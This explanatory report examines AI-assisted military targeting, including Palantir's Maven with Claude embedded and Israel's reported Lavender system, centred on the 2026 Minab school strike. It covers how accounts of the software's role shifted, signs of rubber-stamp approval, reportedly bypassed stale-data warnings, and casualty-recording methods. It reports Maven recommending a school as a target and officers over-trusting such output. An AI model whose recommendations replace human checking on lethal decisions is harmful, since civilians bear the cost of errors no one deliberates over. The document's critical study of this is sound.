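# Who bears the cost when joint military and commercial AI operations bypass human deliberation, and how to measure it

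## What is being counted, and who the parties are

Armed forces now find and check targets with software that private firms build, host and update. The software combines satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and intelligence reports on one screen and proposes what to attack. A person then approves or rejects the attack. Commanders value these systems for their speed, which usually means people spend less time on each decision. When a decision is wrong, civilians may lose their lives or their homes. The government that ordered the strike, the firms that supplied the software and the officers who approved it may lose a great deal, a little or nothing. Measuring how these losses are divided starts with identifying how an attack comes about and who takes part in it.

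### From data to strike

Militaries treat an attack as a chain of stages. The sequence in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain* runs from detecting an enemy object to assessing the outcome of the strike. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several published doctrines into four phases: commanders set goals; staff identify and list targets and match weapons to them; forces carry out the attack; and analysts assess what it achieved. In practice the phases overlap and loop back, so the decision to hit a particular building may originate well before anyone fires.

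A decision-support system is software that gathers data and proposes or ranks targets, while a person formally approves the attack. Blanchard and Bruun find such systems at work from the second phase onwards: nominating targets, tracking them, suggesting a weapon, helping to judge the damage. An autonomous weapon works only in the third phase. Once someone switches it on, it identifies, selects and attacks targets with no further human step. (Some definitions are broad enough to include landmines.)

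For an account of costs, autonomous weapons and decision-support systems differ in how their errors lead to harm. If an autonomous weapon misidentifies a civilian as a combatant, it attacks. The same error in a decision-support system harms nobody until a person believes the output and acts on it. With decision support, there is therefore always a human decision to examine and a person whom the other parties can blame.

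The boundary between a decision-support system and an autonomous weapon can shift with the system's settings. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the US Patriot missile system. In manual mode, the operator decides whether to engage, while in "auto-fire" mode the system itself engages the selected target. They also warn that users of a decision-support system can start to passively approve whatever it recommends. The system's legal category then stays the same, but in practice it differs little from an autonomous weapon.

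### Maven and the firms behind it

The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, the targeting and intelligence platform that Palantir builds for the US military. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to identify people and vehicles in drone footage with computer vision. Google was the first technology partner. It withdrew in 2018 after protests over its part in AI targeting, and Palantir replaced it, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties. Computer Weekly dates Palantir's takeover to 2019.

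Palantir supplies the user interface. According to Shabibi, the Pentagon led the training of the underlying vision algorithms, with help from several defence contractors. Anthropic's language model, Claude, was added in late 2024. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), commanders could then generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance.

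The language-model supplier has since become harder to identify. Anthropic does not allow its models to run fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and it refused to change that policy. *‘We want to use it for everything’* (The Independent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" on 5 March 2026. Klare reports that the Pentagon recruited OpenAI and others to take over the role. *Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban, Clearing Path For Palantir* (Prior, 2026) reports that a federal judge permanently blocked the label in August. Anyone tracing a strike to a model supplier therefore has to establish the date of the strike first, because the model was Claude in the opening days of the Iran war but may have been another in later months.

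The layers matter because errors in one can carry into the next. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes these systems as chains of different algorithms that feed into one another, each with its own flaws. A language model can produce a confident ranking based on a vision model's wrong label, and the two models may come from different companies.

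Maven's use grew quickly after its first trial. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried the platform in August 2020 and that the test did not go especially well. By 2022 the platform was central to the corps's targeting. In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract with Palantir worth up to $480 million, and a year later it raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make the platform a "programme of record" by the end of September. That status brings a dedicated line in the defence budget and about as much permanence as a US military programme can have. Every regional command already used the system, according to Bloomberg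 Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). A Pentagon official told Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, that the number of users had risen from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September.

Making the platform permanent may also change what it is used for. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) quotes a former senior defence official who distinguished a tool that gives people proposed targets to review from one they use to run the targeting itself. The official called the second "a big deal" and thought that a central role for Palantir could lock the military in for a decade. (CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to link all its sensors, weapons and commanders.)

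The military supplies most of the data, and Palantir provides and maintains the platform as a service. In its terms for British public buyers, Palantir (2026) claims no ownership of customers' data, and in other standard terms it reserves all rights in its source code. Neither document is the Maven contract. The platform runs on commercial cloud infrastructure authorised by the Pentagon. Officials told Harper that they now want government-owned data centres operated by contractors.

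The final decision on what to shoot belongs to the military, and Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, has written that humans will always make it. Brian Hudson, in an opinion piece for Foreign Policy In Focus, points out that this arrangement suits everyone involved, because Palantir can say it only supplies a platform, the Pentagon can say the software only supports decisions, and the operator can say the data arrived already ranked.

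### Deliberation, and how it goes missing

Deliberation is the checking and weighing by people, before an attack, that could have changed or stopped it. A signature does not count if the signatory, however senior, could not have refused. In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, Marijan lists what deliberation involves: weighing uncertainty, interpreting context, questioning assumptions, and balancing military necessity against legal and humanitarian duties. She fears that when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them, judgment becomes a procedure.

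The simplest way to lose deliberation is to cut the time spent on each target. An Israeli intelligence source quoted by The Independent said they spent about 20 seconds on each target proposed by a system called Lavender, and handled dozens a day. This is one anonymous account of another country's system, so it does not establish what American practice is. A writer for The Cove, an Australian Army forum, raises a similar concern, noting that published Australian doctrine sets no standard for a commander who approves an AI-authored strike in under 90 seconds.

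Arithmetic shows how the pressure builds. The average attention each target gets is

*reviewers × time worked ÷ number of targets*.

According to The Independent, a former director of the US agency that ran Project Maven put the project's capacity at 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Spending 20 seconds on each would take five to six people working without a pause, and spending ten minutes on each would take 167. Nobody has shown that staff ever faced that many in an hour, but if there are too few people, each recommendation has to get less time.

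A force can also cut the number of reviewers. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that 20 people using Maven did targeting work in 2022 that had taken 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Much staff work of this kind is moving data between spreadsheets and slides, so this is not a hundredfold loss of deliberation. Still, some of the other 1,980 people were presumably in a position to notice that something about a target looked wrong.

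The rules also leave some checks to a commander's discretion. Target vetting, for example, checks whether the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate and current. Where vetting is optional, a hurried staff can skip it without breaking any rule. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that officers may check less because they assume the software "already cross-checks everything". They treat this as a variant of automation bias, the tendency to check a machine's output less than one otherwise would.

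Approval in name only is the hardest case to detect. Hudson describes a person who sees only the final recommendation, cannot inspect the data behind it and has seconds to decide. The log will show a name and a time, as it would for an officer who had spent an hour looking for evidence that the target was wrong.

### Cost caused, cost borne, cost paid for

Arguments about who "pays" for a bad strike tend to confuse three quantities. The cost caused is the loss that would not have happened without the decision. The cost paid for is the part of that loss that someone covers with money. The cost borne is what remains with a person or organization after all payments, insurance and immunities are applied, and whoever is left with it is a cost-bearer.

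In an invented case, a mistaken strike destroys a family's $100,000 workshop, and the army makes a $10,000 ex gratia payment, which is voluntary and admits no legal liability. The decision to strike caused a loss of $100,000, of which the family bears $90,000 and taxpayers bear $10,000. Adding the payment to the original loss, for a total of $110,000, would be double counting, because the payment only moves part of the loss from the family to taxpayers. The software supplier bears nothing unless it loses business.

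An externality is a cost that falls on someone other than the party whose decision caused it. The family's $90,000 is one. The $10,000 is an internal expense for the US government as a whole, but it is external to a command that approved the strike if another office's budget pays it. The payment then gives that command no financial reason to be more careful. If the error began with a supplier's decision to ship a badly tested model, the entire $100,000 is external to the supplier. An account of externalities therefore needs to name the decision-maker, because that choice determines which costs count as external.

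The table gives the layout. "Operators" covers the people who run the system and those who approve its proposals, commanders included.

| Kind of cost | Civilians | Governments and taxpayers | Firms | Operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death and injury | People killed, wounded or disabled | Own troops hit by mistake or in retaliation | Staff hurt while deployed | Death or injury in retaliation |
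| Property | Homes, schools, workshops, livestock | Rebuilding, where a state funds it | Facilities attacked in reprisal | Seldom any |
| Money | Medical bills, lost earnings, displacement | Payments to victims, inquiries, wasted munitions | Lost contracts, repairs to the product (or new sales) | Legal fees, lost pay and promotion |
| Legal exposure | Expense and risk of pursuing a claim | Claims, court cases, complaints by other states | Lawsuits, contract disputes | Discipline or prosecution |
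| Psychological harm | Grief, trauma, fear of further strikes | Care for affected personnel | Distress and resignations among staff | Guilt, trauma, loss of confidence |
| Reputation | Victims wrongly labelled as fighters | Lost trust at home and among allies | Lost customers and recruits | Damaged standing and career |

These entries are places to look. An investigator who finds no evidence for a cell should write "unknown" unless there is evidence that the loss was zero, because the cells hardest to fill are often those of people with the least power to document a loss. The account should also include gains. Maven's user base doubled in the year of the Iran war, so the money entry for firms could easily be a gain.

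### The case for speed

Delay can also harm people, because a missile launcher that survives another hour can fire again at soldiers or a city. Klare reports that US officers credit Maven's pace with disabling Iranian forces quickly and keeping them from recovering. The campaign against Iran hit 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about one every four minutes.

Supporters also argue that the software prevents mistakes. In the demonstration that DefenseScoop covered, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, recalled that analysts who stared at screens for 16 hours a day got tired and missed things. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect fewer copying errors, fewer outdated versions in circulation and a better picture of where civilians are. They note that NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and that a US aircraft struck a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015,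 both despite large staffs and elaborate procedures. A slow process therefore doesn't prove that people deliberated carefully. By November 2026 Palantir itself was using the error-prevention argument to sell its software, with a focus on civilian protection that TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) covers.

The Pentagon's leaders go further. In a January strategy memo from the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", a passage quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. He has also classed barriers in testing and evaluation as "operational risks", according to Air University, the US Air Force's education arm. Here the case overreaches, because it counts the drawbacks of checking but leaves out the benefits.

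There is little evidence that the software has spared civilians. Shabibi examined Maven's early use in Somalia and found no sign that it reduced harm, but he could not attribute any increase to the algorithms either, because the military still keeps secret which strikes they assisted. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who favour wider adoption, conclude that the net effect on civilians will depend largely on the quality of implementation and human oversight.

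The effect of saving time depends largely on how forces use it. Officers who spend it on checking may get both speed and accuracy, but if they spend it on more targets, the total harm can rise even as the software improves. For example, if the error rate halves while the number of strikes triples, mistaken strikes rise by 50%.

Settling such questions for a real attack requires working in a fixed order. An investigator first reconstructs what the software did and how long people considered the target, then counts the deaths, injuries and damage. The investigator next estimates what would have happened if people had had time to check, to separate the harm caused by missing deliberation from the harm that would have occurred anyway. It makes sense only after that to value the harm and trace what governments pay, what firms pay, earn and risk, and what operators and commanders bear. The next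 step is to establish records that outsiders can check, and the last is to set rules that make the responsible party pay. The US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 tests each of these steps.

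## Reconstructing what the software did and how long people considered it

Investigators of a mistaken strike first have to work out how the target got onto the list and who allowed the attack. To do this, they need to know which systems were involved in the decision, what data those systems received, what they returned, who saw the result, how long those people considered it, and who could have stopped the attack.

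The system behind a strike is rarely a single product. A strike planned in Maven may have involved programs from several suppliers and a government database older than all of them. The investigator needs the version of each that was in use that day, since suppliers update their software during a war.

The investigator also needs the target's record as it stood at the moment of approval, because people correct these records after a disaster. A month later, the record may clearly mark a school that it didn't show at approval. The investigator also needs to know whether the software recommended the building as a target or only displayed one that officers had already chosen, because software contributes more to the decision when it recommends the target.

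Stopping an attack takes authority, information and time, and one person seldom has all three. In the Minab case, an analyst had the information seven years before the attack but had no part in the decision. The commanders had the authority but, by several accounts, were in a hurry.

### The school and its database entry

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli campaign against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, most of them children, though the counts differ. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of outside experts, concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact", according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). The mission also found that two munitions hit the school a short time apart. If the mission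 is right, the missiles hit where planners had aimed them, and the error was in choosing the target.

The New York Times (2026) gave the first detailed account of that choice on 11 March, citing people briefed on the military's preliminary inquiry. The school stood on the same block as a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been part of it. Officers at US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters running the war, created the strike coordinates from outdated data. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets, had supplied that data, including a code that marked the building as military.

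The building's change of use was visible in satellite images. The newspaper's analysis of them found that a fence separating the school from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. Watchtowers were removed, three public entrances opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink.

One American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the people planning strikes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, adds that staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The target database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years late, and at least two other intelligence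 databases have never been connected to MIDB.

The Decoder also cites The New York Times for the claim that the imagery was seven years old. The dates don't quite support the usual view that this explains the mistake. Seven years before the strike was early 2019, when the fence had been up for at least two years. A satellite image from 2018 already showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter that relays a Bloomberg investigation. If the seven-year figure is right, planners probably had a picture of a school labelled as a naval facility. A newer picture would have helped only if somebody had looked at it and doubted the label.

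Several organisations had a duty to question the entry. Officers at CENTCOM are supposed to check the data the DIA sends them and to update old data with imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which The New York Times says investigators were also examining. Iran's navy had not been a high priority for the DIA, which had concentrated on Iranian missiles and on China and North Korea. This helps explain why the entry became outdated, but not why nobody rechecked it before the attack.

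### The last days before the strike

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), published by the news site Semafor, describes how such a target would normally be approved. The Minab base would have been a "deliberate" target, meaning one chosen in advance. It would have been on a list that the US had compiled over decades and that military lawyers scrutinise. In the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers look at each target again. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for computer vision software to compare old and new satellite images in detail.

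Because the automated comparison starts only after a person becomes suspicious, it cannot catch a change that everyone has overlooked. Albergotti's experts did not know whether anyone requested the comparison for Minab. They were also describing common practice, which is weak evidence of what happened on an unusually busy day.

Erfan, citing Bloomberg, reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the air campaign, after an order in late February for an extensive assault. Staff had far less time to settle on targets than in earlier conflicts. Maven cut the time needed to build and vet proposed target lists from hours to minutes.

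CENTCOM's civilian-harm team, whose job was to look for civilians, had also shrunk from ten people to one after cuts across the Pentagon. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site.

Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*, published by CNN in July, reports a more serious allegation: senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes the same reporting and places the alerts inside the Pentagon's platform for developing targets.

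CNN's account is hard to reconcile with part of Bloomberg's. According to Bloomberg's sources, some CENTCOM personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and it did not. It is odd that they were waiting for the software to warn them if warnings about old data were already on the screen. The warnings may have been in the underlying database and never carried over into Maven, in which case the fault would lie with whoever designed the connection between the government's database and Palantir's platform. Alternatively, junior staff may have trusted Maven while their seniors, who had seen the warnings, chose to go ahead, in which case the fault would lie with the command. A screenshot of what the approving officer saw would probably settle the matter.

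CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it is also unclear whether it carried out target vetting, which is optional under US doctrine. The Decoder cites a former senior intelligence official who considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

*UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Ynet, summarizes the UN as finding that the US acted on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The other accounts describe an old entry on a standing list and mention no commander. If the US did act on new intelligence, somebody made a new decision about the site shortly before the attack, possibly outside the usual review. Until another source confirms the detail, it should be included only as a single, unexplained report.

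Most of the evidence that could resolve these points exists. The military normally assesses a strike in three stages, and it finished the first two within a week. The third, in which analysts go through all the relevant imagery and intelligence, had not begun by early July, according to Cohen. Sources told CNN that skipping this stage after such a prominent strike was unprecedented. A US official responded that the separate inquiry, led by a general from outside CENTCOM, was meant to replace the third stage. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, and the general submitted findings in April. CENTCOM then let only a handful of officers see them.

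The public record has grown very little since. *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, told Congress in May that the school attack "correlated" with a US strike. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 15 October that senior officials planned to delay the inquiry's release until after the midterm elections. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not announced a release date.

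### How the account of AI's role changed

In March, officials played down the software's role. The people who spoke to The New York Times called the mistake human error and said investigators had considered whether AI models or data-processing programs were to blame, but had found it unlikely that new technology was the cause. A week later, Albergotti's sources went further, saying AI would probably not have made the mistake. A simple internet search could have turned up the school, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

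In a letter quoted by Common Dreams, Democratic members of Congress asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it. In April, *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compared the strike with two earlier ones in Afghanistan, a 2015 attack on a medical facility and a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians.

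In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the unreleased inquiry listed overreliance on AI among the causes of the strike, along with old intelligence and staff cuts. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended attacking the school site, among other places, on the first day, and that some CENTCOM personnel trusted its recommendations too much. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data and says there is no evidence that its software caused the strike.

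The March and September accounts mostly explain different things, though Erfan's headline, with the Pentagon "blaming" AI, treats the second as a reversal of the first. In March, officials were explaining where the false label came from. The label predates the fence, so it can't have come from a language model released years later. In September, the sources were explaining why nobody caught it. People could have made the original mistake and then trusted software to find it.

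It emerged in September that Maven had reportedly recommended the site. A recommendation based on a false label only repeats the error, but a hurried officer may mistake it for independent support. Maven draws on more than 150 data sources, according to *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), a Russian-language summary of Bloomberg's findings. An officer could reasonably assume that its targets had been cross-checked to some extent, even though the case for hitting this building may have rested on one old entry. To judge how far this happened, an investigator would need to know which sources Maven used for the Minab site and whether the recommendation showed their dates.

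None of these sources is neutral. Officials who want the military to keep adopting AI have reason to blame a database, while officers facing discipline have reason to blame a contractor. Bloomberg's sources deserve somewhat more weight because they took part in the inquiry and spoke after it had gathered interviews, whereas Albergotti relied on former officials and people who knew about parts of the campaign. But all of them were anonymous. Retired general David Petraeus said at a conference in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He is probably right, but his statement adds little because nobody had reported otherwise.

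Sources disagree about what Anthropic's Claude did. The New York Times wrote that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti describes a smaller role, scanning and summarising documents. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, writes that Claude, embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That number is suspiciously close to the total number of targets struck, so it may loosely refer to all the targets the platform handled. No account links Claude to the Minab entry. An investigator should record that the model was part of the platform on 28 February and that its effect on this target is unknown.

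Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts. The 60% figure often comes up in these arguments, but it should be left out of the Minab account because it is old and measures how well software recognises things in images. At Minab, the building was already in the database, and the question was what people were using it for.

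*U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the UN mission wrote to Washington three times and received no answer. The mission still found that the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this went beyond negligence to recklessness, meaning that US forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and went ahead. The failure to verify is easy to infer from outside because the site plainly looked like a school, but what commanders knew is much harder to infer. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. CNN's report of bypassed warnings, if correct, would supply the kind of evidence about commanders' knowledge that an outside panel could hardly obtain itself.

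### Signs of deliberation, and how they mislead

Nobody can measure deliberation directly. An investigator can measure things that usually go with it, and each can give a false reading.

The obvious measure is minutes of review per target. Dividing 24 hours by 1,000 targets gives 86 seconds each, but this is the rate of attack. It is a poor measure of review time because staff chose many of the targets in advance and several people worked at once. If 50 reviewers had each worked two 12-hour shifts before the campaign began, they would have had an average of 72 minutes per target. Five reviewers would have had about seven. The actual number of reviewers is not public, so the actual review time per target isn't publicly known.

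Averages also hide the worst days. The campaign's 13,000 targets over 38 days come to about 340 a day, and the first day ran at roughly three times that pace. A long review can still be a poor one. Minab's entry had existed for over a decade and staff had looked at the building repeatedly, so by total time spent it might well count as one of the war's better-considered targets.

The number of targets per reviewer shows how stretched a staff was. A CENTCOM civilian-harm team of ten would have had 100 first-day targets each, and the one person who remained would have had all 1,000. But the ratio is meaningful only if the reviewers did review the targets. No civilian-harm staff looked at the Minab site, which is more informative than any ratio. What each reviewer was looking for also matters. A lawyer who weighs expected civilian deaths against military advantage will work from the file, and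 if the file describes a naval facility, the lawyer has no reason to ask about children.

A very low share of rejected proposals may mean that officers approve whatever appears on the screen. It may also mean that the list was good, or that analysts removed the bad targets before anyone started counting. The share becomes much more useful when the investigator also knows how often the software is wrong. Even if every rejection removes a real error, the number of mistaken approvals is at least

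*(error rate − share rejected) × number of proposals*.

If 10% of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong and reviewers reject 2% of the 1,000, they approve at least 80 wrong targets. The number is higher if some of the rejected targets were valid. A force could also test its reviewers by adding known errors to the queue during exercises and counting how many they catch.

The age of the intelligence depends on which date one uses. A target's record may carry the dates of the last photograph, the last edit and the last confirmation of the building's use. Only the confirmation date bears on whether a former barracks is now a school. Correcting a spelling mistake can update the edit date and make a ten-year-old judgment look current.

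Investigators can learn more by asking whether the reviewer consulted anything outside the target's own file, such as a recent image, a public map or a colleague who knew the area, than by asking only whether staff vetted the target. A reviewer can vet a target by comparing the file with the database it came from. The Minab entry would have passed that check, because the 2019 note was in another system.

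Warnings that officers overrode may be the strongest evidence of all, but the investigator should find out how many of the day's targets carried the same warning. The Decoder notes that US target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. If the target data for Iran was similar, a warning about age may have appeared on so many entries that officers stopped reading it. The finding would then be that a command accepted a known level of risk across hundreds of targets, rather than that one officer ignored one alarm. That would not excuse the commanders, because a list full of warnings is a reason to delay acting on it.

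### An unrecorded case and a disputed one

The Pentagon has evidence about the Minab strike but has withheld it. The February 2024 strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi at al-Qaim, Iraq, is harder to reconstruct. When asked whether AI had played a part, the US military said it had "no way of knowing".

The answer is striking because officials had already spoken openly about AI in that operation. On 2 February 2024, US forces hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in retaliation for a drone attack that had killed three American soldiers in Jordan. Later that month Schuyler Moore, then CENTCOM's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that machine-learning algorithms had helped narrow down the targets, and stressed that people checked what the algorithms proposed. So the military could describe AI's contribution to the operation as a whole but not to the strike that killed a particular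 man. Both statements may be honest, because a platform can log who used it without recording which of its suggestions were used in which decision.

A secret record may come out in court, through Congress, or when a government changes. If nobody made a record, no later investigation can determine the software's share of the cost, and neither his family nor anyone drawing up an account will ever be able to assign any of it to a supplier.

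By contrast, the Lavender case in Gaza has plenty of numbers but no agreement on what they describe. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender used surveillance data to score residents of Gaza on how likely they were to be militants, and had at one point marked as many as 37,000 people. The army reportedly approved the use of Lavender's lists early in the war, after a manual check of several hundred names found the system about 90% accurate. One officer said he spent around 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man.

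The Israeli military rejected this description. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people soldiers may attack, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

If the officers' figures are right, a 10% error rate across 37,000 names means that 3,700 people were wrongly marked. This is not a count of deaths, because the army did not attack everyone the system marked. Checking every name for 20 seconds would take about 206 hours. Checking each for ten minutes would take about 6,200 hours, or three weeks for 50 analysts working 40 hours a week. That is a small amount of labour for an army at war, so a shortage of staff does not convincingly explain such short checks.

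What the officers checked matters even more than how long they took. They assumed the militants were men, so a woman on the list was an obvious error. Checking the person's sex would catch only that error. A man who shared a fighter's name, or had been given a fighter's old phone, would pass however long the officer listened to the recording.

The military described what Lavender is and what the rules require, while the officers described how they used it. Both accounts could be accurate if analysts treated a cross-referencing database as a list of targets and skipped the independent examination. An investigator would need the usage logs to find out whether this happened, and the army has not published them.

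### What the account needs, and what to enter when it is missing

To reconstruct a strike, investigators need the target's record as it stood at approval, the output on the approver's screen, the time between that output and the approval, any warnings and who dismissed them, and the name or at least the rank of everyone with the power to stop the strike. Without these, they can't tell whether the cause was a bad database, a bad recommendation or a reckless order, and the cost would fall on a different party in each case. Investigators can do without the model's internal workings, and often without its exact version.

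When a fact is missing, the entry should give the reason. "Withheld" means an organization has the record and has refused to release it, and the account should name the organization and give the date of the request. "Unrecorded" means nobody kept a record. "Reported" covers statements from anonymous or interested sources, and "disputed" covers reports that a party with direct knowledge denies.

| Fact | Minab | al-Qaim | Lavender |
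|---|---|---|---|
| System's part in the decision | Maven recommended the site (reported); Claude's part unknown | Unrecorded, by the military's own account | Marked people as likely militants (disputed) |
| Data behind the target | Outdated DIA entry (reported); full record withheld | Unknown | Surveillance data (reported) |
| Time per target | Withheld | Unknown | About 20 seconds (disputed) |
| Warnings | Commanders bypassed them (reported) | Unknown | Sample check found about 10% errors (reported) |
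| Who could have stopped it | Senior commanders (reported); names withheld | Unknown | Officers reviewing each name (reported) |

Erfan, EconoTimes and Калинин all relay Bloomberg, and The New Arab relays CNN, so these four articles should count as only two investigations when judging how well a claim is supported.

It is also a mistake to assume that a step took place because doctrine requires it. US practice calls for a review in the last 48 hours before a strike, and an official history might assume that Minab had one. The record should say that the review was due and that no one has shown it took place. A missing fact also should not count in favour of whoever is withholding it. If the software's part in a strike is unknown, the investigator should calculate the later figures twice, first assuming that the software made no difference and then assuming that officers would not have approved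 the target without it, and publish both. The Pentagon could narrow the range for Minab by releasing the findings it has had since April.

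## Counting the deaths, injuries and damage

Every later figure in the account, from the money value of the harm to a supplier's possible share of it, depends on how many people the strike killed or hurt. An investigator can record victims one at a time (casualty recording), use the military's own assessment, estimate a total from incomplete lists, or survey households. Each method misses different people. Only casualty recording routinely connects a named victim to a particular strike, so an account of a single attack should start with it.

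### Recording victims one at a time

Casualty recording means documenting each death or injury individually, with name, place, date, cause and sources. According to Airwars' *Casualty Recording*, the group's researchers monitor local-language news and social media every day, log each allegation of civilian harm, and save copies of the source posts, videos and articles. They group reports of harm at the same place and time into one incident.

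Action on Armed Violence (AOAV), another monitoring group, uses English-language news and leaves out reports that mention only "several" or "numerous" casualties. It would therefore probably miss a strike on a village if only a local Facebook page reported it, or if nobody gave a number.

The researchers then match names. One child may appear in a funeral notice, a relative's post and an official list, with the name spelled differently each time. Researchers can count that child twice if they miss the match, or count two cousins as one if they match too loosely. For Minab, Airwars rebuilt family trees to tell the victims apart. Its list still includes two boys whose names differ in English only by a space. One was eight, and the other, whose name Airwars added in September, is of unknown age. They may be two children, or one child whose name was spelled differently across sources.

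Sources often disagree about the number of dead, so Airwars publishes a minimum and a maximum. Airwars' *Methodology note* (2023), written for Gaza, sets out the rules. Researchers take the latest figure from each source, so if an outlet first reports five deaths and later ten, they use ten. They add missing people only if a source states that they died. They assume that a victim was a civilian unless a source suggests otherwise. If sources disagree about whether the victim was a civilian, the civilian minimum is zero.

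Other recorders set the range differently. Iraq Body Count uses as its maximum the highest number that at least two independent sources have published. If two outlets report 10 deaths, two report 12 and one reports 30, Airwars' range could run from 10 to 30, but Iraq Body Count's would be 10 to 12. A difference between two recorders' maximums may therefore reflect their rules more than any difference between the wars.

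Airwars also locates each incident and grades the evidence. Under Airwars' *Methodology*, a report that names a particular school does not establish an exact location. Researchers need images that show the damage there, because the weapon may have landed nearby. They then grade the harm and the attribution separately:

| Grade | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Harm: confirmed | An armed force accepts responsibility for the casualties |
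| Harm: fair | Two or more credible sources, and likely or confirmed military action nearby |
| Harm: weak | One source |
| Harm: contested | Sources disagree about who did it or whether it harmed civilians |
| Harm: discounted | Evidence that the dead were fighters, that another party was responsible, or that no civilians came to harm |
| Strike: declared | The attacker acknowledges the strike |
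| Strike: likely | Two or more sources name the attacker |
| Strike: contested | Sources name different attackers |
| Strike: single source | One source names the attacker |

The label "confirmed" is misleading because it depends on whether the attacker has accepted responsibility. Airwars (2026) has named 157 people who died at Minab, and weapons experts have identified the missile fragments as parts of a Tomahawk. Airwars still grades the harm only "fair" and the strike only "likely", because the US has not formally accepted responsibility. A researcher who filtered the archive for confirmed cases would exclude Minab but keep an incident with a single admitted death.

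### What militaries count

A military assessment usually starts with staff checking the force's own strike records for a weapon that landed at the place and time in the claim. They know what their force fired, which outsiders rarely do, so they can sometimes rule it out with confidence. They know much less about who was inside a building. If a grieving family gives the wrong hour or only the name of a district, staff may find no matching strike and reject the claim.

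Outsiders have little information with which to check such rejections. The US-led coalition against Islamic State defined a "strike" so broadly that it could mean one bomb on one vehicle or dozens of weapons on a whole compound. Airwars notes that the coalition generally gave only the largest town in a province as the location. British reports gave locations such as "North Mosul". Britain's defence ministry told The Intercept, for its article *The U.S. Military Often Kills Civilians — and Rarely Offers Compensation*, that it did not routinely obtain details of casualties on the ground.

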